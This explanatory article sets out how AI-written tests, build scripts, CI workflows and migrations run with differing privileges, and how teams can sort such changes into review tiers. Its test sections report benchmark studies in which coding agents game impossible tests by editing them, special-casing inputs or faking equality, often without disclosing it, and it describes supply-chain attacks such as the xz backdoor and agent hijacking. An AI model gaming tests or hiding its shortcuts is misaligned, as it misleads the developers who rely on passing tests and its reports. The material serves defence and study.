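# Risk tiers for accepting AI-generated code by where and how it executes

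## What an AI-written file can do when it runs

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools to read a software project, edit files and run commands. Agents write the program code that customers use, as well as tests that check the code, scripts that build it, configuration for the services that run those tests and scripts automatically, and scripts that alter databases. Each of these files is an artifact, and most artifacts are either programs or instructions that another program carries out.

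Teams that accept a lot of AI-written code cannot read all of it with equal care, so some sort changes by risk and check the riskier ones more carefully. The damage a bad file can do depends heavily on its execution context, meaning where, when and as whom it runs, including the credentials and network it can reach. Its privilege is what it may read, change or contact while it runs. A three-line test on a machine that holds a publishing token can do more harm than three hundred lines of page layout, though most reviewers would spend longer on the layout.

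### One pull request, from editor to deployment

Suppose an online shop keeps its code on the hosting service GitHub, and one of its developers asks an agent to let customers attach a delivery note to an order. The agent writes code that stores and displays the note, and a test for that code. It adds an outside package that cleans up what customers type. It edits the build script, which turns source files into something a server can run, and the configuration of the shop's automatic test service. It also writes a migration, a script that changes the structure or contents of a live database, to add a column for the notes. The agent will submit all of this as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main codebase while people and programs check it. Merging the pull request makes the change part of the main codebase.

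The developer first looks at the files in Visual Studio Code, a code editor made by Microsoft. The editor can start other programs as well as display files. Task definitions are stored in a subfolder of the project, so everyone who copies the project receives them. Some project settings contain paths to programs that the editor will launch, and a terminal may run start-up scripts that it finds in the folder. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation gives these as reasons for Restricted Mode. The editor opens any unfamiliar folder in this mode, which disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, extensions, some settings and AI agents. Since agents do not run in an untrusted folder, a developer who has used one in a folder has already trusted that folder, and the trust extends to whatever the agent writes there next.

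Developers use npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, to install a project's dependencies, the outside packages it relies on. A package can include installation hooks, which are scripts that run automatically during installation. npm ran these hooks by default until mid-2026. Version 12, released in July 2026, blocks dependencies' hooks unless the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). When a developer approves a package's scripts, npm records the approval in package.json, a configuration file committed with the rest of the code, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). An agent can edit that file, including the approvals.

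The build and the tests run next, still on the developer's laptop and with the developer's permissions. They can open the developer's files, use the accounts the developer has logged in to, and connect to the internet. Often the agent has already run them several times. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long programming tasks, describes modern coding agents as working in loops of tool use, terminal commands and file edits. Unless the developer has confined the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with fewer permissions, its code has by now run repeatedly without anyone's approval on a machine full of personal credentials.

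The agent pushes its work to a branch, a separate line of changes inside the shop's repository, and opens the pull request. This triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds, tests and often publishes code when somebody submits a change. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a workflow file in the project lists what to run and which events trigger it, such as the opening of a pull request. A workflow contains jobs, and each job is a series of steps that run on the same server, called a runner. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, though companies can use their own machines. A fresh machine makes it harder for malicious code to persist into the next job, but it doesn't stop the code from using whatever is available there while it runs.

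The runner holds a temporary token for the repository and any secrets that the workflow uses. Secrets are credentials, such as publishing tokens or cloud keys, that a team stores for its CI jobs or services. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. An edit to that file, like the one the shop's agent just made, can therefore change which secrets the workflow can read. Harmful code could also reach the runner without such an edit. *Poisoned Pipeline Execution*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, covers malicious code both in the CI configuration itself and in files that the configuration calls, such as scripts, unit tests and linters (programs that check code for common faults).

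Passing tests are evidence that the program code in a pull request works, but they are worth very little as evidence for an edit to the workflow that runs them. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, a study of 26,999 pull requests, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) point out that such an edit gets "zero independent assurance" from passing, because the workflow it changes is the one that checks it.

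A colleague reads and approves the change only at this stage. The developer then merges it, which starts another workflow with stronger credentials. That workflow runs the migration against the live database, under an account that may alter tables, and then deploys the program by putting the new version on the servers that customers use. Some teams deploy first and migrate afterwards, or spread a migration over several releases. A team can also add a checkpoint here, such as GitHub's option to require a reviewer's approval before a job gets the secrets of a deployment environment. Large companies also deploy gradually. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes staged rollouts, including "canary" releases that go to a small share of machines or users before the rest, while engineers watch logs and are ready to roll the change back.

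### Approval to run and approval to merge

Code from the shop's pull request had run in several places before the colleague looked at it. If the colleague had found a line in the test that sent a cloud key to a stranger, refusing the change would have kept the line out of the codebase, but the stranger would still have the key. Review before merging protects the main codebase and everything downstream of it, but not the laptop and the runner, where the code has already run.

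For this reason a team has to decide separately whether to let a change run and whether to merge it. In April 2021 GitHub began holding back workflows on pull requests from first-time contributors until somebody with write access approved them (GitHub, 2021). Each approval covered only the current commit, so a contributor could not get harmless code approved and then run different code under the same approval. Outside contributors usually open pull requests from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. GitHub's current *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes before approving a run, and to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. GitHub also requires approval for pull requests from Copilot, its own coding agent, unless an administrator turns the requirement off.

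Merging code and running it call for different kinds of review. A reviewer deciding whether to merge wants to know if the feature works, if the code is clear, and if the team will regret it in a year. A reviewer deciding whether to let the code run can ignore nearly all of that and look for anything that reads credentials, contacts an outside address or alters a workflow. Clumsy code may well be acceptable to run but not to merge. On a developer's own laptop, there is usually no comparable checkpoint for code in a project the developer already trusts. The developer approves the run by typing the command or by having given the agent permission to run it.

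### What fixes an artifact's privilege

How much an AI-written file can do when it runs depends on the identity it runs under, the credentials it can read, the network it can reach, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

On a laptop, an AI-written file runs with the developer's identity. On a GitHub runner, it runs mostly with the identity of the job's token. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that this token works only for the one repository and expires when the job ends. If the team has not restricted the token, it can allow as much within that repository as a colleague's write access does, including altering releases. A migration runs as a database account, and production code runs as whatever account the company gave the live service.

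Which credentials the code can read depends on how the run began. When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary pull-request event, GitHub gives the job read-only permissions and no secrets. A pull request from a branch inside the repository gets different permissions, and malicious code there could try to take secrets or use a token with write access. The shop's agent worked on a branch inside the repository, as any employee would. GitHub blanks out secrets in run logs, but its documentation says this is not a "true security boundary", because code can deliberately print a secret in a disguised form. *Defining Software Development Pipeline Attacks* (2026) makes the more general point that the platform protects the runner from outsiders, but code running inside it can use whatever source code, files and credentials the developer has provided. An attacker who can change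 that code can therefore use them without breaking into the runner.

Network access matters because a thief gains little from a credential that cannot leave the machine. Code on a GitHub runner can normally send data to an outside server with an ordinary web request. GitHub's 2026 overview of recent attacks and defences describes a firewall for runners, then in technical preview, that logged outbound traffic but could not yet block it.

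Changes to code are the easiest to undo, and leaks of information are the hardest. A team can delete a branch or revert a commit in seconds, but once somebody has copied a key, the team can only revoke it and find out what the thief did in the meantime. A job's token is short-lived, but this gives limited protection because, according to GitHub, an attacker can automate stealing and using it within fractions of a second.

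The table gives typical answers for the main kinds of artifact.

| Artifact | When it runs | Where | Typical privilege | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Before merge, while the agent works and again in CI; usually after merge too | Developer's machine or agent's sandbox; CI runner | The developer's own access locally; in CI, the job's token and any secrets available to the job | Usually easy to clean up, unless the test leaks a credential or changes a shared system |
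| Build scripts and installation hooks | At every build or installation, before and after merge | The same machines; for hooks in a published package, its users' machines as well | As for tests, plus control over what goes into the finished program | A clean rebuild repairs the program; leaked credentials and copies already in use remain |
| CI workflows | On an event such as a push, a pull request or a scheduled time | CI runner | Repository token and the secrets that the workflow includes, sometimes for publishing or deployment | The file is easy to revert; a published release or a leaked secret is not |
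| Migrations | Usually after merge, close to deployment; earlier on test databases | A runner or server with a connection to the database | Permission to alter or delete tables and their contents | A new column is easy to remove; deleted data comes back only from a backup |
| Production code | After deployment, for as long as the service is up | Company servers or customers' devices | The live service's credentials and customers' data | Rollback is often quick; wrong payments, lost data and disclosures outlast it |

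A project's configuration can change almost every cell in the table. A test submitted from a fork may have no access to valuable secrets, while the same test from an internal branch can read a cloud key if the job loads one. A runner inside a company's own network can reach systems that a rented virtual machine cannot. The npm version also matters, because npm 12 blocks a newly added dependency's hooks until someone allows them, while older versions run them by default. The table is a guide to where to look, but finding out what an artifact can do in a particular project requires checking that project's settings.

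### Mistakes, gaming and attacks

An AI-written file can be harmful because the model made a mistake, because it gamed its task, or because an attacker got malicious code or text into the project.

An honest mistake is one the agent makes while trying to do what the developer asked. GitHub lists hardcoded secrets and insecure dependencies among the faults Copilot's code can introduce, and by default the agent scans its own work for them before completing a pull request. In the shop's case, the agent might write a migration that locks the orders table on a busy afternoon, or a test that clears a database other than the test database. Such mistakes aren't targeted, so the damage depends on where they happen to occur, and the same carelessness does much less damage in a page template than in a migration.

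Gaming a task, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means satisfying the measure of success without doing the work it was supposed to measure. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the forms it takes in software tasks. An agent may tamper with the tests, their sample data or their expected outputs, or have some tests skipped. It may write code that fits the visible tests and little else. It may also reason about how the hidden grading works and shape its final patch accordingly. Some cases are hard to classify. In one of the paper's examples, an agent recalled an instruction about leaving the tests alone and then created a separate test file to try something out, which many human programmers would have done without thinking it wrong.

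How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task and on how developers trained the model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that leading coding models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, but rarely try to do so on easy problems. *SpecBench* cites Thaman (2026), who found that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Both results come from benchmarks, and *Coding or Cheating?* deliberately sought out hard tasks, so neither gives a rate for everyday work at a company. They are still relevant to how much a passing test proves when the agent that wrote the code could also edit the test.

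An attacker can introduce text, or can introduce code through a compromised package or an outside pull request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "agent hijacking" for an attack that places malicious instructions in data an agent is likely to read, such as a web page or a bug report, causing it to take harmful actions. In the attacks on open-source projects that GitHub reviewed, intruders typically entered a single project, stole its credentials and used them to spread to others. The 2025 compromise of the build tool Nx followed the same pattern. Attackers will look for files that have high privilege and get little review, so a policy that exempts a class of files from review makes that class more attractive to them.

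The US government makes similar distinctions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates adversarial attacks on models, models with a planted backdoor, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens a system. The first two categories both involve attackers. The third could cover honest mistakes as well as gaming, although NIST's examples are specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Separating mistakes from gaming helps when deciding how to check a change, because the same check works differently on each. Running the tests is a good way to find mistakes, but a poor way to find gaming if the agent has had access to the tests. If an attacker is involved, running the tests may set off the attack.

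### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of changes that receive the same level of checking before acceptance. Changes in the lowest tier might merge after automatic checks alone, while those in the highest might need approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for certain files. Published schemes usually assign changes to tiers by some combination of path, size, author, track record and predicted risk.

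Path means the location and name of the files in a change. Size usually means the number of changed lines or files. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes tiers that depend on size and on whether a change touches security-sensitive paths. Author can mean a person's role, or whether a human or a program wrote the change. Track record is the history of earlier changes from the same source, such as how many a team had to revert. Predicted risk is a statistical model's ranking of changes by how likely they are to cause trouble. Meta's review system, described by Adams and colleagues, uses author, track record, path and predicted risk together.

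Measures such as change size and track record are proxies for different things that are harder to measure. A small change is easier to read and its mistakes are easier to spot, but its size doesn't affect which credentials the code can use. An agent's good track record is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, because a hijacked agent can still have an honestly earned record.

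A file's path comes closest to showing its execution context, since tests, workflows and migrations tend to be in recognisable places, but it can mislead. To study how long pull requests took to merge, Soualhi and Suleiman sorted files by path into infrastructure, tests, automation scripts, application code and maintenance. Their rules count a package.json file outside the application folders as maintenance, along with documentation. That grouping is reasonable for their study but would be a poor basis for a risk tier, because npm 12 keeps its list of packages allowed to run installation scripts in package.json.

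A risk score depends on what its model learned to predict. Meta's score estimates the chance of a bad outcome, primarily a production incident (a failure in a live service that engineers trace to a change). A test that leaks a credential from a runner may cause no such failure, and the leak happens before the merge decision that the score informs.

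## Tests: code that runs before it is approved

A test is a small program that calls another piece of code and checks the result. For the shop's delivery notes, the agent might write one that saves a note containing a malicious script and checks that the stored copy no longer contains it. Test code can steal data from the machine it runs on or damage that machine, though reviewers often treat it as harmless because customers never run it. Locking down the machine limits the theft. A bad test can also make broken code appear to work, and locking down the machine doesn't prevent that.

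### How a test runner finds and runs code

Developers usually run tests with a single command. It starts a test runner, which searches the project for test files, runs them and lists the failures. By default, pytest, a popular runner for Python, picks up files whose names begin with "test_", among others. According to its documentation, pytest loads these files by importing them. Importing a Python file runs the code at its top level, so a harmful line there would run before pytest called any tests.

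Many tests need setup, such as a temporary database with a few invented customers. pytest calls this a fixture, and projects usually keep shared fixtures in files named conftest.py. The test runner finds these fixtures automatically, according to the pytest project, so a test can use them without importing conftest.py. A reviewer who opens only the test may therefore miss code that runs before it. In JavaScript projects, the usual test command runs whatever package.json lists under "test", which doesn't have to be a test runner.

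Test code runs with all the permissions of the developer or CI job that started it, because an operating system grants permissions to accounts and processes and doesn't distinguish tests from other programs. Removing these permissions by default would break many legitimate tests, which write temporary files, start local servers or connect to databases.

Jeevan Jutla of Gecko Security demonstrated how easily a stranger's test can get into this process through a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that developers download to extend a coding agent. VentureBeat reported that the installer copies nearly the whole folder into the project, including any test files. Two common JavaScript test runners, Jest and Vitest, then find those files and run them along with the project's own tests. Set-up code in the files can read credentials before any check begins, so it makes no difference whether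 the tests pass. Developers often commit the folder so that colleagues can use the skill, and the colleagues' laptops and the CI service then run the tests too.

The security scanners that VentureBeat examined read a skill's instructions and the scripts the agent would run, but not its test files. Jutla only demonstrated the method, and VentureBeat described no attack that used it. The security company Snyk did find 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 marketplace skills, but its count doesn't show whether any of the payloads used tests.

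### Malware in projects that people were asked to run

Attackers have had most success with a simpler method, which is to ask a developer to run a project. In the Contagious Interview campaign, active since at least December 2022, they pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency or AI companies and give applicants a coding task. Microsoft (2026) reported that the applicant usually downloads a project from a well-known code host and either runs it or opens it in Visual Studio Code and agrees to trust its author. The project then installs a backdoor, and the attackers collect cloud credentials, signing keys, password stores and cryptocurrency wallets. In a related campaign that Microsoft (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, some of the malicious code was in an altered copy of a common JavaScript library and ran when the developer started the application.

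The group behind the campaign infected at least 30,000 devices in 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026, and stole funds or credentials from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. These figures come from an advisory by agencies in Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany, summarised in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026). The advisory calls the group WaterPlum, and *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) treats the two names as equivalent. The device count covers every file that applicants downloaded during interviews, so it doesn't show how many infections began with a test command. Security companies are also targets. Elastic Security Labs found one version after the group posted a fake job, with a "coding challenge" attached, in Elastic's own community chat.

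In some attacks, running the test command started the malicious code. One malicious project that indepth.dev analyzed had separate commands for starting, building and testing the application, but all three launched the same server file, so an applicant who ran the tests first as a precaution would have been no safer. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes an attack on more than 100 existing repositories in which the intruder set a harmful program to start through several developer tools, including the project's test command. Test files can also carry harmful material that the tests never execute. In the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz, a build script extracted the malicious code from test data.

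None of these cases required an AI agent. However, a developer who asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project working delegates this step to it, and the agent will routinely install the dependencies and run the tests.

### Passing tests as false evidence

Suppose the shop's clean-up code fails on notes that contain a certain kind of link. The agent could repair the code or tamper with the failing test. It could also use special-casing, which means leaving the tests alone and adding a line to the program that recognises the test's exact note and returns the right answer for that note only.

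A reviewer who reads the changed test files can see any tampering. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code tells reviewers to watch for tests that the agent deleted or skipped instead of fixing. Some of these edits are legitimate, because a project may skip a test on a system that lacks some feature. *The Verification Horizon* warns that changes to which tests run need to be distinguished from such legitimate compatibility rules. Special-casing is harder to spot because it is in the program code, often among hundreds of other new lines.

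An agent can also produce false evidence without gaming the tests. If it misreads the request and then writes both the code and the test, the mistake goes into both, and the test passes. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software for cloud services, similarly notes that AI tools can change code and tests together, so the bugs they introduce often don't fail the tests. Reviewers easily catch this in a small change but can miss it in a large one.

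### How often models cheat

Cheating on tests is difficult to measure on ordinary tasks, because someone has to judge whether the model earned each pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving models tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. It adapts tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (real bug reports from open-source projects with many files). One version of each task changes the expected answer of a single test so that it contradicts the written description. Another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Models are told to follow the description, to stop if the tests are faulty, and not to modify the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

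When one test was altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

On the tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the runs where they cheated, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one run, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so two incompatible checks both passed. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often a test had called a function and returned a different answer the second time.

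These percentages measure what a model does when it cannot pass the tests honestly, which is rare in most projects. They also depend on whether the tests or the description should be believed. In a real codebase the tests are sometimes more up to date than the description, and a programmer who followed them might be right. Zhong and colleagues stated in the instructions which took priority, so a pass in their experiment does at least show that the model disregarded its instructions.

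Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks, whereas *Coding or Cheating?* found shortcuts mainly on hard problems. One explanation for the difference is that all of Zhong and colleagues' tasks were impossible, so even a skilled model could not pass without cheating, and finding a shortcut itself requires some understanding of the codebase.

Other evaluations provide similar evidence. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which o3 replaced a timing function to trick the scoring program. They also note that Anthropic included impossible tasks in its system card for Opus 4.1, a document about the model's testing, but did not disclose how it built or scored them.

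A more recent study, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026), tested three Claude models on the puzzle half of *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 puzzles with one altered test (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a puzzle with contradictory tests. Every cheat was a special case in the program code, and none left an edited test behind, so a reviewer who checked only the test files would have found nothing wrong. Ghosh analysed 55 cheats, including some from runs with a warning about monitoring. In 16 of them, the model wrote the special case before running any test, evidently to fit tests it had read.

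The Claude results show that cheating persists in current models and varies greatly even among one company's models. They don't cover other developers' models. They also don't show a trend since 2025, because Ghosh used different tools and allowed fewer attempts than Zhong and colleagues, and did not run the SWE-bench tasks, where most of the earlier cheating occurred.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they did, although the newer Claude models in their study cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. In Ghosh's study, the middle model of the range cheated by far the most. *SpecBench* compared agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks, from file parsers to operating system kernels. Weaker models had larger gaps between the two, but these gaps reflect ordinary failure as well as cheating. Some agents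 had stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table, which is plainly cheating, while others had written features that worked individually but not together, which may just be poor engineering.

### Protecting the evidence

The easiest countermeasure is to change what the agent reads before it starts. The table shows how often models passed impossible tasks before and after such changes. "Repository tasks" are those from SWE-bench.

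| Change | Model | Tasks | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5 | Puzzles, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5 | Repository tasks, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repository tasks, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
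| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | Repository tasks, contradictory tests | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | Repository tasks, contradictory tests | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Notice that a person will review the work | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Puzzles, one altered test | 37% | 10% | Ghosh |
| Instruction not to special-case tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Puzzles, one altered test | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |

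These few words had large effects, and Ghosh measured no loss of honest passes on the original puzzles. But instructions worked much less well on the repository tasks, which are closer to everyday work, and the option to stop had much less effect on Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. Neither would deter an attacker who has hijacked the agent.

Making the tests read-only is a firmer measure. Zhong and colleagues did this by restoring the original test files before scoring, which helped most with models like Opus 4.1 that usually cheated by editing them. It does not prevent special-casing, and it can miss files that the agent adds. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench restores a known list of test files but leaves new set-up files in place, and these can change the results that the runner reports. In a working team, many honest changes require new or updated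 tests, so somebody still has to decide which edits to allow. Meta, for example, has had differing rules for changes to tests.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero in the same experiments, because a model cannot write a special case for an input it has never seen. However, the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Programmers learn a lot about how code is meant to behave from its existing tests, and an agent that cannot see them has to guess.

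As a compromise, the team can let the agent see the usual tests and have another person or a separate model write more from the description alone. *SpecBench*, a benchmark, uses held-back tests for the same purpose. The separate author won't copy the agent's mistakes, but can misread a vague description in the same way. Writing a test for every new feature also takes time that the team had hoped to save.

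A team can also use a second model to look for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' study, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the repository tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had kept the wrong behaviour for "backward compatibility". Ghosh's monitor caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, but those cheats were simple and the tasks were short.

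Asking the agent for a final report may work nearly as well, at least for now. When Ghosh asked each model for one, all 55 reports on cheating runs mentioned the special case. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs. This approach relies on the agent's honesty, which is reasonable for the opportunistic cheating Ghosh observed but not for an agent under an attacker's control.

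### Protecting the machine

A team can limit what test code can steal by running it in an environment that holds no valuable data or credentials. Microsoft advises developers to do coding tasks from recruiters in an isolated environment, such as a disposable virtual machine, and never on a work computer with access to production credentials or internal repositories. It also recommends short-lived credentials instead of long-lived ones in local files. The same reasoning applies to an agent's sandbox and to the CI runner that first executes a pull request.

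Ghosh's experiment is a strict example. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with no network connection and limits on memory and running time. After the container stopped, the host copied out the agent's files and reran the tests in a new container. Malicious test code in either container would have had no credentials to steal and no way to send anything out. Rerunning the tests also protects against an agent that tampers with the first container. It doesn't catch code with a special case written to pass the tests, because that code passes on any machine.

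Isolation also interferes with honest work. Five of the 202 honest runs triggered an alarm for trying to reach the network, and some agents were only trying to install a standard numerical package. A team can supply common packages in advance, but tests that check whether the program works with a real payment service or cloud account cannot run without a credential. Using a separate test account with little money and no customer data reduces what a thief can gain from those tests. Where that isn't possible, someone has to read the test before it runs.

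## Build scripts, installation hooks and project settings

A test runs because somebody asked for it, but much of the other code in a project runs as a side effect of another action, such as building the program, installing a package or opening a folder. In the shop's pull request, this applies to the edited build script, the new package that cleans up customers' text, and any settings file the agent changed.

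### Code that runs as a side effect

In many C projects, a build begins with a configure script, which checks the machine type and the available compiler and libraries, then writes build files to match. A build file lists the steps that follow. Make, CMake, Gradle and Maven each have their own build file format, and all four let a step start other programs.

Before version 12, npm automatically ran the installation hooks of every package in a project's dependency tree, including indirect dependencies, according to Durnas in *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years*. A developer who added one package could therefore run scripts from packages they had never heard of. Installing a Python package can also run code through its set-up file, according to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of how coding agents follow installation instructions.

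Some editor and agent settings also start programs when someone opens a project.

| Code | What starts it | Whose machine | With what rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configure script | Preparing a build from source | A developer's, a CI runner, or the build server of a Linux distribution | Those of the account that starts the build |
| Build file | Every build | The same machines | The same, plus control over the finished program, which later runs on end users' machines with their rights |
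| Installation hook | Installing the package, or another package that depends on it | A developer's, a CI runner, or that of anyone who installs a published package | Those of the person or job running the package manager |
| Editor or agent settings | Opening the project and trusting it | That of each developer who opens it | The developer's own |

### The xz backdoor

The best-known attack through a build script is the 2024 backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A user called "Jia Tan" began contributing to the project in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer with the right to publish releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

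Jia Tan kept the two parts of the backdoor in different places. The payload was in the public repository, inside two compressed files in the test data folder. A compression tool needs such files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. But no test in version 5.6.0 used these two, as Freund (2024) noted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that disclosed the attack.

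A modified build script activated the payload. The script was only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributions commonly build from. When somebody built xz from one of these archives, the added code ran at the end of the configure step. It checked for 64-bit Linux, a particular compiler and linker, and a build for a Debian or RPM package, the formats that most distributions use. If all of these were present, it changed the build files to extract the hidden code from the test data and insert it into xz's library, liblzma. Otherwise, the build produced an ordinary library. Freund thought the package condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

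The code went through the build server to reach its target, OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with the system's start-up manager, and the modified version loaded the library. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys. Anyone with the matching private key could then run commands on the server as an administrator, without a valid login.

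A reviewer of the repository could have noticed that two unreadable files were added as test data but no test used them. There were more clues later, when the backdoor caused crashes and errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and Jia Tan responded with workarounds and new versions of the two files. But each of these changes had a plausible explanation, and the reviewer could not have seen the script that used the files, because it was in neither the repository nor the source archives that GitHub generates from it. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the script, but a difference between the two was not suspicious in itself, because release archives for C projects of this kind normally contain generated build scripts that the repository lacks.

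Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind was reporting errors. He was not reviewing xz at the time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found that the original project was the source. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the bad versions had reached few systems apart from pre-release ones, and distributors quickly went back to older versions. In August 2025, the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made system images.

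Although the xz backdoor was not AI-written, it is relevant to any policy that sorts AI-written changes by file type, because the policy would have treated these files the same way whoever wrote them. The payload was hidden in test data, so it would have gone unnoticed under a rule that exempted test data from review. Sending every build script to an expert would not have caught the malicious one, because it never appeared in a pull request. Checking the author's track record would not have helped either, since Jia Tan had spent more than two years building one.

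For honest mistakes, the label "test data" is a good guide to risk, because a wrongly made sample file usually does nothing worse than break a test. Few attackers are likely to spend years earning trust on a compression tool, but an attacker who hijacks a team's coding agent doesn't need to, because the agent can already add files to the repository. If the agent can also edit the build script, the attacker can put one part of a similar attack in a test file and the other in the build script. Both parts would at least be in the repository, where a reviewer could find them.

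### How AI-written build code fares in practice

Most AI-written changes to build files are far more mundane. In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) studied 387 GitHub pull requests in which AI agents changed 945 build files for Maven, Gradle, CMake and Make. They ran an automatic checker on the old and new versions of each file to find "code smells", which are signs of poor design that make later errors more likely.

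In 824 of the files, it found no smells before or after the agents' changes. A manual review of 100 of these suggested that the agents had mostly made simple changes, such as updating a version number. Agents added 364 smells to 66 files and removed 54 from 31 others. The remaining 24 files had smells that the agents neither fixed nor made worse.

Five of the added smells were credentials written directly into a build file. The most common, with 97 cases, was a wildcard in place of a dependency's version number, which lets the build tool accept any version that fits a pattern. The checker rates this as medium severity because it makes builds unpredictable. It can be a more serious security problem, because a later build may download and run code that did not exist when the reviewer approved the file, even if nobody has edited the file since.

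Developers merged 238 of the 387 pull requests (61.4%). They usually merged them unchanged as soon as the automatic checks passed, often with only a short note of approval.

The study had no comparison group of human changes, so these figures don't show that agents write worse build files than people do. The merge rate covers all the pull requests, and most of the files in them had no detected faults, so quick approval was often reasonable. Results varied widely between agents. GitHub's Copilot added 226 smells across 266 files and OpenAI's Codex added 53 across 326, though the two may have worked on different kinds of tasks. The checker looks for known kinds of careless design, so it would have missed deliberately deceptive code like the xz script.

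### Packages that models invent

Language models sometimes write the names of packages that don't exist. Almost anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. An attacker who notices that a model keeps inventing a certain name can publish malware under it and wait for developers or agents to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The usual baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues of 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the November 2026 version of his results, rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek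 V3.2, the only open model of the five, was at 4.80%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least near the top of the range. Commercial models had barely improved, since the best of the 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo, had already reached 3.59%.

These errors are hard to count because some names that look invented are correct. For example, a Python program that uses the package opencv-python imports it under the name cv2. Churilov's earlier versions had counted some such names as inventions and had relied on outdated lists of packages. He corrected both problems by checking every candidate against the live registries in two rounds, at least 12 hours apart, and each model's rate fell by about a fifth.

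The rate of invented packages also depends heavily on the kind of request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and found rates of 0–10% for routine coding, but 40–73% for prompts designed to elicit invented names. Churilov tested models that answered single questions without looking anything up. His study did not cover agents that can search the registry, which may do much better. Checking that a package exists gives limited assurance, because an attacker may have already registered the invented name.

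An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. More than half were one character away from a real package's name. But registries block some names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of his list.

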